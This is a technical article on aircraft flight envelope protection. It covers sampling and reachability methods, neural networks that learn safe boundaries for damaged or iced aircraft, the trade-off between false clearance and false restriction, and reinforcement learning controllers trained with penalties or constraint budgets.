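Linear approximations also save computing time. Nguyen, Orndorff and colleagues (2026) used them in *Reachability-Based Design Optimization for Aircraft Maneuverability* to calculate which states a blended-wing aircraft could reach from steady flight, because they had to repeat the calculation for each candidate design. These approximations are reliable near the steady condition but less reliable near stall, where lift no longer increases linearly with angle of attack. A neural network can also replace the grid, but its errors are harder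 to bound.

### Sampling extreme manoeuvres

Yin and colleagues instead estimated an envelope from random simulations (the Monte Carlo method). They looked for states that an aircraft can reach from steady flight within 1.5 s and from which it can return to steady flight within another 1.5 s. They call the set of these states the dynamic envelope. It is not quite the safe set, because its definition does not limit load factor or angle of attack along the way.

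The aircraft was a simulation model of Lockheed Martin's Innovative Control Effectors design, a tailless fighter with 13 control effectors, including flaps, moving wing tips and steerable thrust. The envelope had seven variables: altitude, speed, angle of attack, sideslip and three rotation rates. Altitude and speed change little in 1.5 s, so the protection system limited only the other five.

If the simulated controls moved at random, most of their effects would cancel out and few flights would get near the boundary. Yin and colleagues used a result from Hamilton-Jacobi theory to avoid this. When an aircraft's motion depends linearly on its controls, the best control always sets each effector to one of its extremes. Their "extreme control effectiveness" method has five steps:

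1. Pick a random condition in steady, level flight, between 10,000 and 30,000 feet and Mach 0.4 and 1.2.
2. Draw six random numbers that define a direction, three for the aircraft's velocity and three for its rotation.
3. Move every effector as far as its limits allow, whichever way pushes the aircraft in that direction.
4. Simulate one time step, draw a new direction, and continue until 1.5 s have passed. Store the final state.
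5. Repeat many times, then run the simulation backwards in time to find states from which the aircraft can return to steady flight.

They used 10,000 samples and a statistical technique called kernel density estimation, which replaces each sample with a smooth bump and adds the bumps together. They then multiplied the forward and backward results and scaled the peak to 1, which gave every state a score between 0 and 1. A protection system can use the slope of this score to act gently before the aircraft reaches the edge of the envelope. A score of 0.5 means that the combined density of sampled flights is half as high at that state as at the peak, not that the aircraft has a 50% chance of recovery. The density depends partly on how the method draws its manoeuvres.

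The team tested the envelope in two simulated manoeuvres, chosen because the fighter lost control in both without protection. In the first, the commanded angle of attack rose to 90° and fell back within 4 s. In the second, the commands for angle of attack and sideslip each went to 50°, with opposite signs and 2 s apart. Two kinds of protection prevented loss of control in both manoeuvres. One converted the score into fixed limits and capped the command, and the other reduced the command throughout.

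These tests show that the envelope was useful in two cases, but not that its boundary was right. No other method could handle all seven variables, so the authors had nothing to compare the envelope with. Instead, they checked that it changed in sensible ways. It grew when the recovery time was longer or the aircraft was lighter, and it widened in yaw when the fighter could steer its thrust.

They also describe the estimate as conservative, because every sample comes from a flight the simulated aircraft can make. That is a good argument for the samples, but the smoothing extends the envelope beyond them. The fixed limits used a cut-off at about 1% of the peak score, which could lie outside every sample. The method also did not search for the worst gust, as a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation would.

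The claimed saving in time is also uncertain. By the paper's formula, sampling *n* variables is 3.56<sup>*n*</sup> times faster than using a grid of 20 points per variable, or about 7,200 times faster for seven variables, at a statistical error of 0.001. If its unknown constant factor is ignored, the formula behind this estimate gives roughly 180 million samples to reach that error. The researchers used 10,000, after finding that the envelope's size and shape had settled by then. The method makes a seven-variable estimate possible, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

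Storing the result takes another grid. The ranges and step sizes listed for the paper's onboard database imply about 8.6 million entries, even with rotation rates spaced 30°/s apart. In the pitch example, a rate of only 10°/s moved the latest safe starting point by 4.5°. Yin (2018), in *Envelope Estimation and Protection of Innovative Control Effectors (ICE) Aircraft*, the thesis that preceded the paper, names further limits: the computation is too slow to run in flight, the simulated controls do not respond to what the aircraft does, and aircraft damage is left for future work.

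### When not every limit can be met

A specification can be so strict that it rules out the only way to survive. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) point out that conflicting limits can leave a small or empty safe set. They therefore rank the limits. The aircraft must always respect the important ones but may break the others, called soft constraints, for a set total time. This tolerance is written into the specification, unlike that of a Boeing soft limit, which a pilot crosses by pulling harder.

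Later work also accounts for how far the aircraft goes past a limit. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) divides flight conditions into nominal, degraded and critical. An aircraft may fly in nominal conditions indefinitely, must never enter critical ones, and accumulates a penalty for every moment in degraded ones. The envelope contains the states from which it can land without the total penalty exceeding a maximum *Q*, under any disturbance within its bounds.

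Their example is a fixed-wing aircraft that loses its engines at a height of up to 36 m. Airspeeds from 66 to 79 m/s are nominal, and those below 61 or above 84 m/s are critical. The descent angle can be at most 3°, and the aircraft must touch down at a nominal speed while sinking at no more than 0.91 m/s. In degraded conditions the cost per second is

*ℓ* = 1 − exp(−*Kz*/*D*)

where *z* is the distance from the nominal region, *D* is a scaling distance and *K* sets how steeply the cost rises. The cost is close to zero just outside the nominal region and approaches 1 further away. With *Q* = 5, the aircraft can therefore always spend 5 s in degraded conditions, and longer if it strays only slightly. That is a generous budget, because descending from 30 m at these speeds and angles takes only about 7 s at the fastest.

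At 30 m, the aircraft could land safely only from states in the degraded region, at all three cost settings that the authors plotted. A specification that allowed only nominal speeds would have ruled out every safe landing from that height.

Mballo and colleagues also proved that raising the cost can only shrink the envelope or leave it unchanged, and that small changes in cost do not change it abruptly. A designer can therefore search for the lowest cost that meets a given requirement. When they required the envelope to include no more than 35% of the degraded region, the greatest safe height was 33.5 m. This percentage is a share of the region's volume, not a measure of how long any particular landing spends there. They suggest measuring individual flights in future work.

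The aircraft model is also very simple. It has three variables (airspeed, flight path angle and altitude) plus a fourth that tracks the remaining budget. In this model, the pilot can set the angle of attack instantly, without the delay and overshoot of the pitch example.

### What a specification must state

A complete specification states the variables and their limits, the time horizon, the disturbances, the aircraft's configuration, the icing and damage covered, and what the aircraft may give up when it cannot meet every limit.

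The variables needed to specify a safe envelope depend on the aircraft. Yin and colleagues left out pitch and bank angles because a fighter should be able to reach almost any attitude. An airliner's specification would need those angles. It would also need rates of change, because a specification with angle of attack alone cannot express the rule that recovery must start by 10.5° when the angle is rising at 10°/s.

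The time horizon has to be long enough to include a coming limit violation. In the pitch example, an aircraft at 13° and 10°/s that applies full nose-down elevator with no delay is at 14.6° after 0.2 s, so a 0.2 s horizon would count the state as safe. The angle passes the 15° limit less than 0.1 s later. A longer horizon can only shrink the safe set, because the aircraft has to stay within its limits for longer. It has the opposite effect on the dynamic envelope of Yin and colleagues, because the aircraft gets more time to recover. A horizon of 1.5 s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition of the envelope is used.

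Designers have to state the maximum disturbance they assume. An upward gust of 17 m/s, a speed used in the FAA's load rules, would add almost 5° to the angle of attack of an aircraft flying at 200 m/s. The safety guarantee fails if real gusts are stronger than designers assumed, but assuming gusts that are too strong may leave no safe set at all.

Configuration includes weight, centre of gravity, flap setting and the control surfaces that still work. Icing and damage change the limits. In *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016) note that Airbus's fixed limits assume a healthy aircraft, and that ice can make the wing stall at an angle well below them. They calculate their own limits from lift estimates updated in flight, with a deduction for uncertainty.

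A simplified version of their bank-angle formula, without the thrust term, gives a maximum bank of 50° in a level turn for the aircraft from the V-n diagram, which can pull 1.56 g at 75 m/s. If ice reduces its maximum lift by 20%, the limit drops to 37°. Deducting another 10% of the original maximum for uncertainty lowers it to 24°. The formula is quick enough to use in flight, but it balances the forces at a single moment and omits the overshoot of a fast roll or pull-up. Any network trained on such limits would inherit their assumptions, which would have to appear in its operational design domain, the declared conditions in which it is meant to work.

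People have to decide what the aircraft may give up. A calculation can show that flying 5 m/s outside the nominal speed range makes a landing possible, but it can't determine whether the extra load on the structure is acceptable. Mballo and colleagues suggest basing the penalty for leaving the nominal region on the condition of the individual aircraft, so that one near the end of its fatigue life would have less freedom to leave than a newer one.

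## Can a neural network learn where the safe boundary lies?

A neural network can learn an estimate of the safe boundary, and researchers have built networks to do this since the 1990s. One kept a small helicopter within a rotor limit in flight, and others have kept simulated aircraft within limits on load factor and angle of attack. What a network learns depends on its training material, which can be measurements taken in flight, envelopes already computed by another program, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself, or recordings of past flights. The tests are good evidence that the estimates are useful, but much weaker evidence about whether networks wrongly label unsafe conditions as safe, because most tests cover only a few manoeuvres.

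### Predicting the distance to a known limit

For the early networks, engineers supplied the limit, such as a maximum load factor, and the network predicted how much further the pilot could move the controls before the aircraft reached it. Horn, Calise and Prasad (1998), in *Flight envelope limiting systems using neural networks*, did this for a simulated XV-15, a tilt-rotor whose rotors swing forward to act as propellers. The pilot felt the approaching limits as forces on several control axes at once. They also used the system to limit load factor and angle of attack on a V-22, another tilt-rotor, and pilots in a real-time simulator flew along the limits without exceeding them.

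*Direct Adaptive Flight Envelope Protection* (Gürsoy, 2016) explains dynamic trim, the idea behind much of this work. After the pilot moves the stick, angle of attack and load factor soon settle at new values, while airspeed keeps changing slowly. The network takes the slow quantities and the control positions as inputs and predicts the values at which the fast quantities will settle. Engineers train it beforehand on large simulated data sets. Other groups trained networks to predict a fixed time ahead. In one case this was between 0.25 and 0.5 s, which is too short if the aircraft takes longer to respond.

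Networks trained beforehand need data for every combination of weight, speed and configuration. Yavrucuk, Unnikrishnan and Prasad (2003), in *Envelope Protection in Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, avoided this by letting the network learn during the flight. They began with a rough linear model and added a network to correct it:

d*y*/d*t* = *Ay* + *Bu* + *ν*

Here *y* is the quantity to be limited, *u* is the command, *A* and *B* are constants, and *ν* is the network's output. The network takes the slow quantities, the command and the measured value of *y* as inputs. It learns the linear model's error, and its weights change continuously to reduce the difference between the predicted and measured *y*. To find the largest permissible command, the computer sets *y* to its limit and d*y*/d*t* to zero, then solves for *u*.

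Suppose *y* is the load factor above 1 g, *u* is an elevator command in degrees, *A* is −2 and *B* is 0.5. At the limit of 2.5 g, *y* is 1.5, and the linear model alone gives a largest command of 6°. If the aircraft responds more strongly than the model predicts and the network has learned a correction of 0.5, the largest command falls to 5°.

Yavrucuk's team flew the system on a Yamaha R-Max, an unmanned helicopter, to prevent rotor stall. In forward flight, the blade moving backwards meets slower air than the others and can stall if its airspeed drops too far. The team calculated a measure of this airspeed from the helicopter's sensors and assumed a lower limit of 375 feet per second. The helicopter dashed to a point 600 feet away, then flew backwards to its starting point. On the first flight, the network only made predictions, and the helicopter crossed the limit as the network had predicted.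 On the second flight, the computer used the predictions to reduce the acceleration commands, and the helicopter stayed within the limit.

This evidence comes from real flights, but only two, with one limit and one command. The engineers chose the limit of 375 feet per second themselves, so the flights show that a network can learn how a helicopter responds to commands, not that it can learn where the rotor stalls. A proof in the paper guarantees that the prediction error stays bounded, but the bound could be large. The method also assumes that the limited quantity is highest once it has settled, which would be false for an angle of attack that overshoots.

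In 2009, a NASA-sponsored study by Tang, Roemer and colleagues, *Methodologies for Adaptive Flight Envelope Estimation and Protection*, tested a related method in simulations of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a small-scale airliner, flying at 90 knots. Without protection, a 5° elevator pulse lasting 1 s took the aircraft past an assumed limit of 2 g. Protection based on a linear model kept it below 2 g but gave up some performance. Adding a network that learned in flight reduced this unnecessary restriction, allowing the aircraft to use the full 2 g without exceeding it.

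The network in that test predicted only 0.05 s ahead, which would be too late for the aircraft in the pitch example, because that aircraft takes 0.2 s to respond.

Learning in flight is risky because the network also learns from bad data. Two vanes froze on the XL Airways A320, and a network trained on their readings could have learned that pulling the stick back does not raise the angle of attack. Tang and colleagues did not consider sensor faults. Gürsoy made the learning steadier by training on stored measurements as well as current ones, and the weights converged better in simulation. But measurements stored from a frozen vane would be wrong too. Certification is also difficult because a network that changes in flight is no longer the one that engineers tested. Gürsoy notes that engineers used a function fitted to flight-test data to give the CH-53K heavy-lift helicopter predictive load-factor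 cues.

### Estimating the envelope of a damaged or iced aircraft

Damage can change an aircraft's safe limits, and computing a new envelope takes too long in an emergency. Several groups have therefore computed envelopes before flight for many kinds of damage, and trained networks either to reproduce them or to identify which one applies.

Norouzi, Kosari and Sabour published a system of the first kind in 2019, which Mishra describes in a review, *Real-time estimation of impaired aircraft flight envelop using feedforward neural networks*. The system's envelope consists of the steady manoeuvres that the damaged aircraft can hold, each defined by an altitude, a speed, a flight path angle and a rate of turn. The networks take in the altitude, the flight path angle and a description of the failure. Describing structural damage takes 102 numbers, the coefficients of the aerodynamic forces and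 moments. Describing a failed engine takes one, and describing a failed rudder, aileron or elevator takes two.

The system has 63 parts, one for each possible combination of six kinds of failure, including single failures. It uses 50 small networks, each of which predicts one point on the boundary. The researchers trained each network ten times, each time with different starting weights and a different split between training and test data.

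The main attraction of the networks is their speed. *Real-time Trajectory Optimization of Impaired Aircraft based on Steady State Manoeuvres* (2024) reports that they produce the whole envelope accurately and in fine detail in about 2.2 s. It also argues that methods which build up the envelope piece by piece around the current flight condition may not find the outer boundary before the aircraft crosses it.

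But the networks need the damaged aircraft's 102 coefficients, which its computers would first have to estimate from flight data. Training covers only failures that engineers thought of. An envelope of steady manoeuvres also differs from the safe set, because the aircraft can hold any condition inside the envelope but may still overshoot a limit on the way there.

Zhang (2019), in *Database-driven online safe flight envelope prediction and protection*, used learning to identify the damage, and left the boundary to a conventional solver. Zhang computed envelopes for a Cessna Citation business jet with various amounts of the wing, vertical tail or horizontal stabiliser missing, and stored them in a database. After damage, the system works in five steps:

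1. Compare the measured forces and moments with those expected of an undamaged aircraft, and raise an alarm if they differ too much.
2. Estimate the aerodynamic coefficients again from the new measurements.
3. Pass the coefficients to a classifier, which names the damaged part and how much of it has gone.
4. Retrieve the matching envelope, or interpolate between two stored ones.
5. Use its edges to cap the commands that reach the flight control system.

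In simulation, excessive pilot commands made the damaged aircraft lose control when the system lacked the new envelope. With the retrieved envelope, the aircraft stayed under control as long as the damage was not too severe.

Zhang compared a neural network classifier with a support vector machine, which separates classes by placing the dividing surface as far as possible from the examples on either side. The support vector machine handled cases between two classes better. Both made more errors as sensor noise and outside disturbances grew.

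A single error in classifying damage can mislabel many flight states. If a wing has lost 40% of its span and the classifier reports 20%, the computer retrieves an envelope that is too big, and every state inside it but outside the true envelope becomes a false clearance. Reporting 40% when the loss is 20% produces false restrictions over the same region. An accuracy score that counts both mistakes equally does not distinguish between them.

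The steps before classification have weaknesses as well. A sudden gust can set off the alarm just as damage does. Estimating the coefficients requires moving the control surfaces. In the open-loop tests Zhang moved them 5° each way, which might be unwise in a damaged aircraft, but Zhang expects the flight controller to move them enough as it steadies the aircraft. The damage data came from wind-tunnel tests of NASA's Generic Transport Model, and Zhang applied them to the Citation because the two aircraft have similar shapes.

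Tang and colleagues had proposed a similar library for jammed or weakened control surfaces, which are easier to model than a broken wing. In one simulation, the left elevator lost 60% of its effectiveness. Their detector flagged the fault within 0.4 s and estimated the remaining effectiveness at close to the true 40%. They did not extend the library to structural damage, where the possible cases are much harder to list.

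Ice also shrinks the envelope, usually over minutes. Antonakis and Kraïem's *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection* cites work by Yue and colleagues (2025), who used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to estimate the severity of icing on a drone. The drone's protection laws then adjusted to that estimate. As in Zhang's system, a network that underestimates the severity would leave the limits too wide.

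### Training a network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

A network trained to reproduce stored envelopes can be no better than the solver that produced them, and grid solvers can handle only a few variables. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, needs no such solver because its network learns from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation instead of from labelled examples. The network represents the value function *V*, the largest margin the aircraft can keep from every limit under the worst disturbance.

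In the version that *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses, the learned value function has the form

*V*(*x*, *t*) = *h*(*x*) + (*T* − *t*) *N*(*x*, *t*)

where *h* is the present margin to the limits, *T* is the end of the period and *N* is the network's output. At time *T* the second term vanishes, so *V* equals *h* exactly, as it should. Training then proceeds as follows:

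1. Pick random states and times.
2. Calculate *V* and its slopes from the network.
3. Put them into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, whose left side should be zero. The amount by which it differs from zero is called the residual.
4. Adjust the weights to make the average residual smaller.
5. Begin with times close to *T* and gradually include earlier ones.

In the pitch example with turbulence, suppose the network has learned *V* = 15 − *α*, which ignores how fast the angle of attack is rising. When the angle is rising at 10°/s, this *V* falls by 10° every second whatever the elevator does, so the residual has a size of 10 and training will change the weights. For the correct function, *V* = 15 − *α* − *r*²/30, the residual is zero.

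Since there is no grid, memory and training time depend mainly on how complicated *V* is, and much less on the number of variables, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* explains. DeepReach uses units based on sine waves, which give the smooth slopes that a safety filter uses to choose its corrections. *From Space to Time* (2025) reports training a network of this kind for a drone's safety filter.

A small average residual does not guarantee an accurate boundary. Errors accumulate as the solution works backwards from *T*, so a residual of 0.1°/s could grow into an error of 1° over 10 s. The average can also be low while the residual is large in a small region that the random samples rarely reach. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) points out that DeepReach's solutions had looked accurate in practice, but nobody had measured how closely they satisfied the equation. It gives a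 way to formally bound the error.

Complicated systems remain difficult. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), a successor to DeepReach produced ripples in the value function of a powerful quadrotor. Where a ripple crosses zero, the network wrongly marks a small region as safe or unsafe. The paper proposes a method that doesn't use the network's slopes during training. In its developers' own comparison, only this method found a valid safe set for both the quadrotor and two cars in a narrow passage.

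Other successors start training from approximate solutions that are quick to compute. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends the method to models in which no formula gives the best control and the worst disturbance, using a numerical solver to find both during training.

For flight safety, the direction of the error matters more than its average size. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, observe that a learned value function is as free to be too high as too low, so rare situations can produce false clearances with no warning. They train the network to stay below the true *V*. It does so if it meets two conditions in every state:

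*V* ≤ *h* and ∂*V*/∂*t* + max<sub>*u*</sub> min<sub>*d*</sub> ∇*V* · *f* ≥ 0

The second condition means that the best control can keep *V* from falling, whatever the disturbance does. An aircraft that starts with *V* at zero or more can therefore keep *V* there, and since *h* is never less than *V*, the aircraft stays within its limits. Mathematicians call a function like *V* a subsolution.

In the pitch example with turbulence, the function 15 − *α* − *r*²/20 meets both conditions but is too cautious. At *α* = 11° and *r* = 10°/s it gives −1°, while the true *V* is 0.7°, so it would restrict the aircraft unnecessarily. The function 15 − *α* − *r*²/40, which ignores the turbulence, fails the second condition and gives false clearances.

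Jang and Xiao reward the network for classifying as much space as safe as the conditions allow, and they search for states that break the conditions and train on them. *ConDR* (2026) has a similar aim, and trains the network towards the solution of an equation shifted by a margin. The guarantee holds only if the conditions hold everywhere, which training on samples makes more likely but does not prove.

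Jang and Xiao's application is a robot avoiding obstacles. A winged aircraft near the stall is a different problem, because the equation needs an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, the function *f*, and aircraft models are usually least reliable near the boundary. If the model puts the stall in the wrong place, even a network that satisfies the equation perfectly will give the wrong boundary.

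### Placing the boundary where the model becomes uncertain

In May 2026, Antonakis and Kraïem of ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, presented a method that uses that unreliability to define the boundary. Engineers specify no limits. A network learns to predict the aircraft's motion from recorded flights, and the protection system keeps the aircraft in conditions where the predictions are well supported by data.

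Their network has 400 hidden units called radial basis functions, each of which responds according to the input's distance from that unit's center point. Its 15 inputs are 12 numbers for velocity, rotation rates and orientation, plus the aileron, elevator and rudder commands. It outputs the same 12 numbers for the next moment. The training data came from four recordings of a person flying a simulated aerobatic aircraft, 362 s in total at 50 samples per second, or about 18,000 samples.

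They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means fitting the model repeatedly to random selections of the same data. Where the fits disagree about a weight, that weight is uncertain. A standard formula converts this into uncertainty about the predictions:

*S*(*x*) = *J*(*x*) *S*<sub>w</sub> *J*(*x*)<sup>T</sup>

*S*<sub>w</sub> describes the spread of the weights and how they vary together, and *J* is the sensitivity of each output to each weight in state *x*. The result, *S*, is a covariance matrix, which can be pictured as an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions where the prediction is less certain. A state counts as known if its ellipsoid fits inside a reference ellipsoid, whose covariance is 10 times that of the training data. Covariance is a squared measure, so this allows about 3.2 times the usual uncertainty. The researchers found that the exact factor mattered little,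 because the uncertainty rises steeply outside the data.

Every 0.1 s, the controller predicts the next 4 s of flight. If the predicted flight enters unfamiliar conditions, the controller applies a penalty that grows with the excess uncertainty. It works out how each earlier command contributed to the penalty, changes the commands slightly to reduce it, and adds the correction to the pilot's inputs. A second penalty, on control movement, keeps the controller from interfering when there is no danger. An ordinary personal computer was fast enough to run the controller.

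The researchers tested the method on four more recorded sequences in the same simulator. One contained gentle flying, and the protection changed the commands very little. In the other three, the pilot combined elevator, aileron and rudder to provoke stalls. Without protection, the angle of attack reached as much as 50°. With protection, angle of attack and sideslip both stayed within ±15°, although nobody had given the system the stall limits.

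This result is impressive for six minutes of data, but it is narrow. Antonakis and Kraïem left a formal check of stability for future work, so there is no proof that the protection itself will not make the aircraft oscillate or depart from controlled flight. The tests used recorded commands, so they do not show how a pilot would react to a system that moves all three controls. The training data and the tests also came from the same simulator.

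It is also unclear why the protection treated a stall as unknown, since the training data included recordings in which the pilot stalled the aircraft on purpose, with angles of attack above 100° and rotation rates above 200°/s.

The paper does not explain this, but the most likely reason is that the stalled samples were thinly spread. An aircraft rotating at 200°/s turns 4° between samples, and each stall develops differently, so few samples lie close together. Any one sample is missing from about 37% of the bootstrap selections, so the fits disagree strongly where a prediction depends on a single sample. They agree much better where it depends on five, because all five are missing less than 1% of the time. The simulated aircraft's departures were also very sensitive to how it entered the stall, which adds to the disagreement.

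If so, the boundary marks where data is scarce, and the tests went well because data happened to be scarce where flight was dangerous. If engineers added several hours of recorded stalls to the training set, stalled flight could count as known, and the protection would then wrongly allow it. The extra data might not make the predictions accurate, either. If similar stalls sometimes roll left and sometimes right, all the fits could predict the average, no roll, and agree closely on something that never happens.

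Antonakis and Kraïem present a boundary that moves with new data as an advantage for flight testing, where pilots expand the envelope step by step. That is reasonable if engineers decide which recordings to admit, but they are then deciding what is safe by selecting data instead of setting limits. The boundary can also be too restrictive, because a steep sideslip that the aircraft handles well will count as unknown if no pilot has flown it.

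The estimated uncertainty may also be misleading far from the data. If the hidden units are the common bell-shaped kind, their outputs all fade to zero far from their centres. Every fit then gives nearly the same output, so the estimated uncertainty falls again. If a violent gust threw an aircraft well outside the data, there might be no penalty to push it back.

### Weighing false clearance against false restriction

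A network's boundary will have some error whatever it learns from, and engineers have to decide whether it should more often overestimate or underestimate the safe region. Ordinary training penalises both errors equally, so the network makes each about equally often. A state on the estimated boundary then has roughly an even chance of being unsafe.

A false clearance, which can lead to a stall or an overloaded wing, is usually far worse than a false restriction, which gives up some manoeuvrability. Suppose engineers judge it to be 999 times as bad. If *p* is the probability that a state is unsafe, the expected harm is 999*p* from calling it safe and 1 − *p* from calling it unsafe, so calling it safe is better only when *p* is below 1 in 1,000.

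If the error in the estimated boundary follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1°, it exceeds 3.1° on the dangerous side once in 1,000 times. To limit the chance of crossing the true boundary to that level, the protection has to stop the aircraft 3.1° short of the estimate. Reducing the chance to one in a million requires a margin of 4.8°, and one in a billion requires 6°.

With an estimated limit of 15°, a margin of 3.1° leaves a usable angle of attack of up to 11.9°. If lift is proportional to angle of attack, the example aircraft at 75 m/s can then pull 1.24 g instead of 1.56 g, and its steepest level turn falls from 50° of bank to 36°. A network with half the error would need half the margin, so the pilot could use more of the envelope at the same risk.

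The weights should depend on the situation. At cruising altitude, a pilot can usually do without the last few degrees, but in an escape from terrain, a false restriction could cause a crash. If a false clearance is only nine times as bad as a false restriction, the acceptable chance rises to 1 in 10 and the margin shrinks to 1.3°.

All these margins are calculated by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, which may describe everyday errors well but rare ones badly. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1° on 99% of flights but 5° on the remaining 1%, when there is ice on the wing or damage that the training data did not include. The standard deviation over all flights is only 1.1°, so the problem is easy to miss. But a margin of 3.1° now fails 3.6 times in 1,000, and reducing that to 1 in 1,000 takes a margin of 6.4°.

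A network's errors are also not independent from one flight to the next, because a trained network gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs. If it places the boundary 4° too high for one combination of weight, flap setting and Mach number, it will do so on every flight that meets that combination, even if its average error rate over the whole envelope is 1 in 1,000.

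## Can a controller be trained to stay inside the envelope?

Reinforcement learning can produce controllers that usually stay inside the flight envelope, but training alone does not guarantee that they always will. The simplest method subtracts from the reward whenever the aircraft crosses a limit. Engineers can also cap the violations allowed, or train the controller to maximise its smallest margin from the limits instead of its total reward. None of these methods needs a boundary computed beforehand, because the controller learns the limits by crossing them in a simulator.

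### Penalties in the reward

*Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024), by Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues at Istanbul Technical University, is an early example. They trained a network to keep a simulated F-16 fighter inside its flight envelope, aiming to avoid the long manual tuning that a conventional protection law needs. The pilot commands a pitch rate, and the network adds a correction of between −20 and 30°/s to that command before a conventional control law moves the control surfaces.

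The network has seven inputs: load factor, angle of attack, bank angle, roll rate, pitch rate, the gap between commanded and actual pitch rate, and dynamic pressure (½*ρV*²). It has one hidden layer of 40 units. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward of each possible correction, and the training program adjusts the first network to produce corrections with higher estimates.

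The reward at each step has these parts:

- 0.1 points for still flying.
- A cost for failing to follow the pilot's command.
- A cost for angle of attack, which starts at 90% of the limit and equals ((|*α*| − 0.9*α*<sub>max</sub>) / 0.9*α*<sub>max</sub>)² before weighting.
- Similar costs for load factor and pitch rate, which start only at the limit itself.
- A penalty of 400 points if at least two of these three quantities stay beyond their limits for 2 s, or 600 if any one exceeds its limit by 50%. Either penalty ends the flight.

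The angle-of-attack penalty is small near the limit. An aircraft exactly at the limit loses (0.1/0.9)², or about 0.012 points, before weighting (the paper does not list the weights), and gains 0.1 points for still flying. A single quantity could also stay 40% beyond its limit for a whole flight without triggering either of the large penalties.

Every training flight lasted 10 s and began in level flight at Mach 0.6 and 500 m, with a constant pitch command chosen at random. Catak and colleagues compared the network with a classical protection law in three scenarios. When the pilot commanded 25°/s nose-up, the largest command used in training, both kept the aircraft within its limits. The classical law followed the command better at first, but the network followed it better later, using more of the available angle of attack. Both also handled a 10°/s nose-down command. In the third scenario,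 the aircraft rolled at 60°/s while the pitch command changed from nose-up to nose-down. During this reversal, the aircraft crossed its limits under the classical law but stayed within them under the network.

These scenarios show that a small network can learn to protect an aircraft, and that it can handle a reversal that one particular classical law cannot. They do not show how often the network fails, and they give little evidence about other speeds and heights, because every training flight began from the same condition. The researchers had designed the classical law themselves, so a better one might have passed the third test too.

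They also tested constant pitch commands from −10 to 25°/s in steps of 0.5°/s, for a total of 71 runs. At the most negative command, the aircraft briefly exceeded its negative limit. The researchers accepted this because they had defined failure as an excess lasting at least 2 s. That definition is lenient for a load limit, because the first pitch-down command on Qantas 72 lasted less than 2 s. When they repeated the runs with a roll command added, the aircraft's motion oscillated and the network failed to handle two of them. They attribute this to the training, which had never included a roll command, so the network gave little weight to roll rate and bank angle.

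### Why a penalty is not a limit

Suppose a manoeuvre earns 1 point and has a one-in-1,000 chance of a 400-point penalty. The expected loss is 0.4 points, so the manoeuvre is worth 0.6 points on average and training will favour it. Raising the penalty to 2,000 points increases the expected loss to 2 points, so training will discourage the manoeuvre. But it will still favour a manoeuvre that earns the same reward with a one-in-10,000 chance of the penalty, because the expected loss is only 0.2 points. However large the penalty, training will favour the manoeuvre if the risk is small enough. If engineers make the penalty enormous, the controller may learn to avoid the task altogether.

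Discounting weakens penalties further. Most training programs value a future reward slightly less than a present one, and Catak and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per step. A 400-point penalty that arrives 200 steps later then counts for 400 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 54 points.

The way a penalty grows also matters. A 2.9 kg fixed-wing drone, which van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained to pursue other aircraft, kept stalling in early simulations. The team first ended each simulated flight when the angle of attack passed 25°. Many flights ended this way, but the controller did not learn to avoid the stall. Penalising every angle of attack was not an option either, because the wing needs some to produce lift. What worked was a penalty that started at a warning angle, 10° in the simulated flight they plot, and grew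 to its maximum at a higher limit:

*p* = (1 − e<sup>−3*a*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−3</sup>)

Here *a* is 0 at the warning angle and 1 at the limit, and *p* reaches 82% of its maximum halfway between them. Halfway from its threshold to the limit, the F-16 penalty is only a quarter of its value at the limit, so it gives the controller much less incentive to turn back early.

In that simulated flight, the finished controller kept the angle of attack within ±10°. But it moved the rudder rapidly back and forth, making the drone yaw from side to side, and the same thing happened in real flights. Earlier versions, trained with a weaker angle-of-attack penalty, had moved the elevator back and forth instead. Training doesn't penalize a controller for exceeding a limit that the reward leaves out, and this reward had no term for sideslip.

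### A budget for violations

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the task and the limits apart. The aircraft earns rewards for its task and separately runs up a cost, such as 1 for each step outside a limit. The training program looks for the controller that will

maximise *J*<sub>r</sub> subject to *J*<sub>c</sub> ≤ *β*

where *J*<sub>r</sub> is the expected total reward over a flight, *J*<sub>c</sub> is the expected total cost and *β* is the budget. A common approach, which *SHAPO* (2026) sets out, is to combine them into one quantity:

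*J*<sub>r</sub> − *λ*(*J*<sub>c</sub> − *β*)

The Lagrange multiplier *λ* is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training improves the controller using the current *λ*, then raises *λ* if the cost is over budget or lowers it if the cost is under, but never below zero. Engineers therefore choose the budget, and training finds the matching penalty. A budget of one step outside the limits per 100 flights is easier to defend than a penalty of 400 points.

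However, the budget limits only the average across flights. With a budget of one step per flight, a controller could stay inside the limits for 999 flights and spend 1,000 steps outside them on the next. At 50 steps per second, that is 20 s, long enough to lose the aircraft. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) raises the same objection for obstacle avoidance, where a brief violation may be a collision.

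Setting the allowed average violation to zero does not solve the problem. The average can't be negative, so the penalty rises after every violation and never comes down, which tends to make the controller too cautious. The training program also estimates the average from a limited number of flights, and a rare violation may not occur in any of them.

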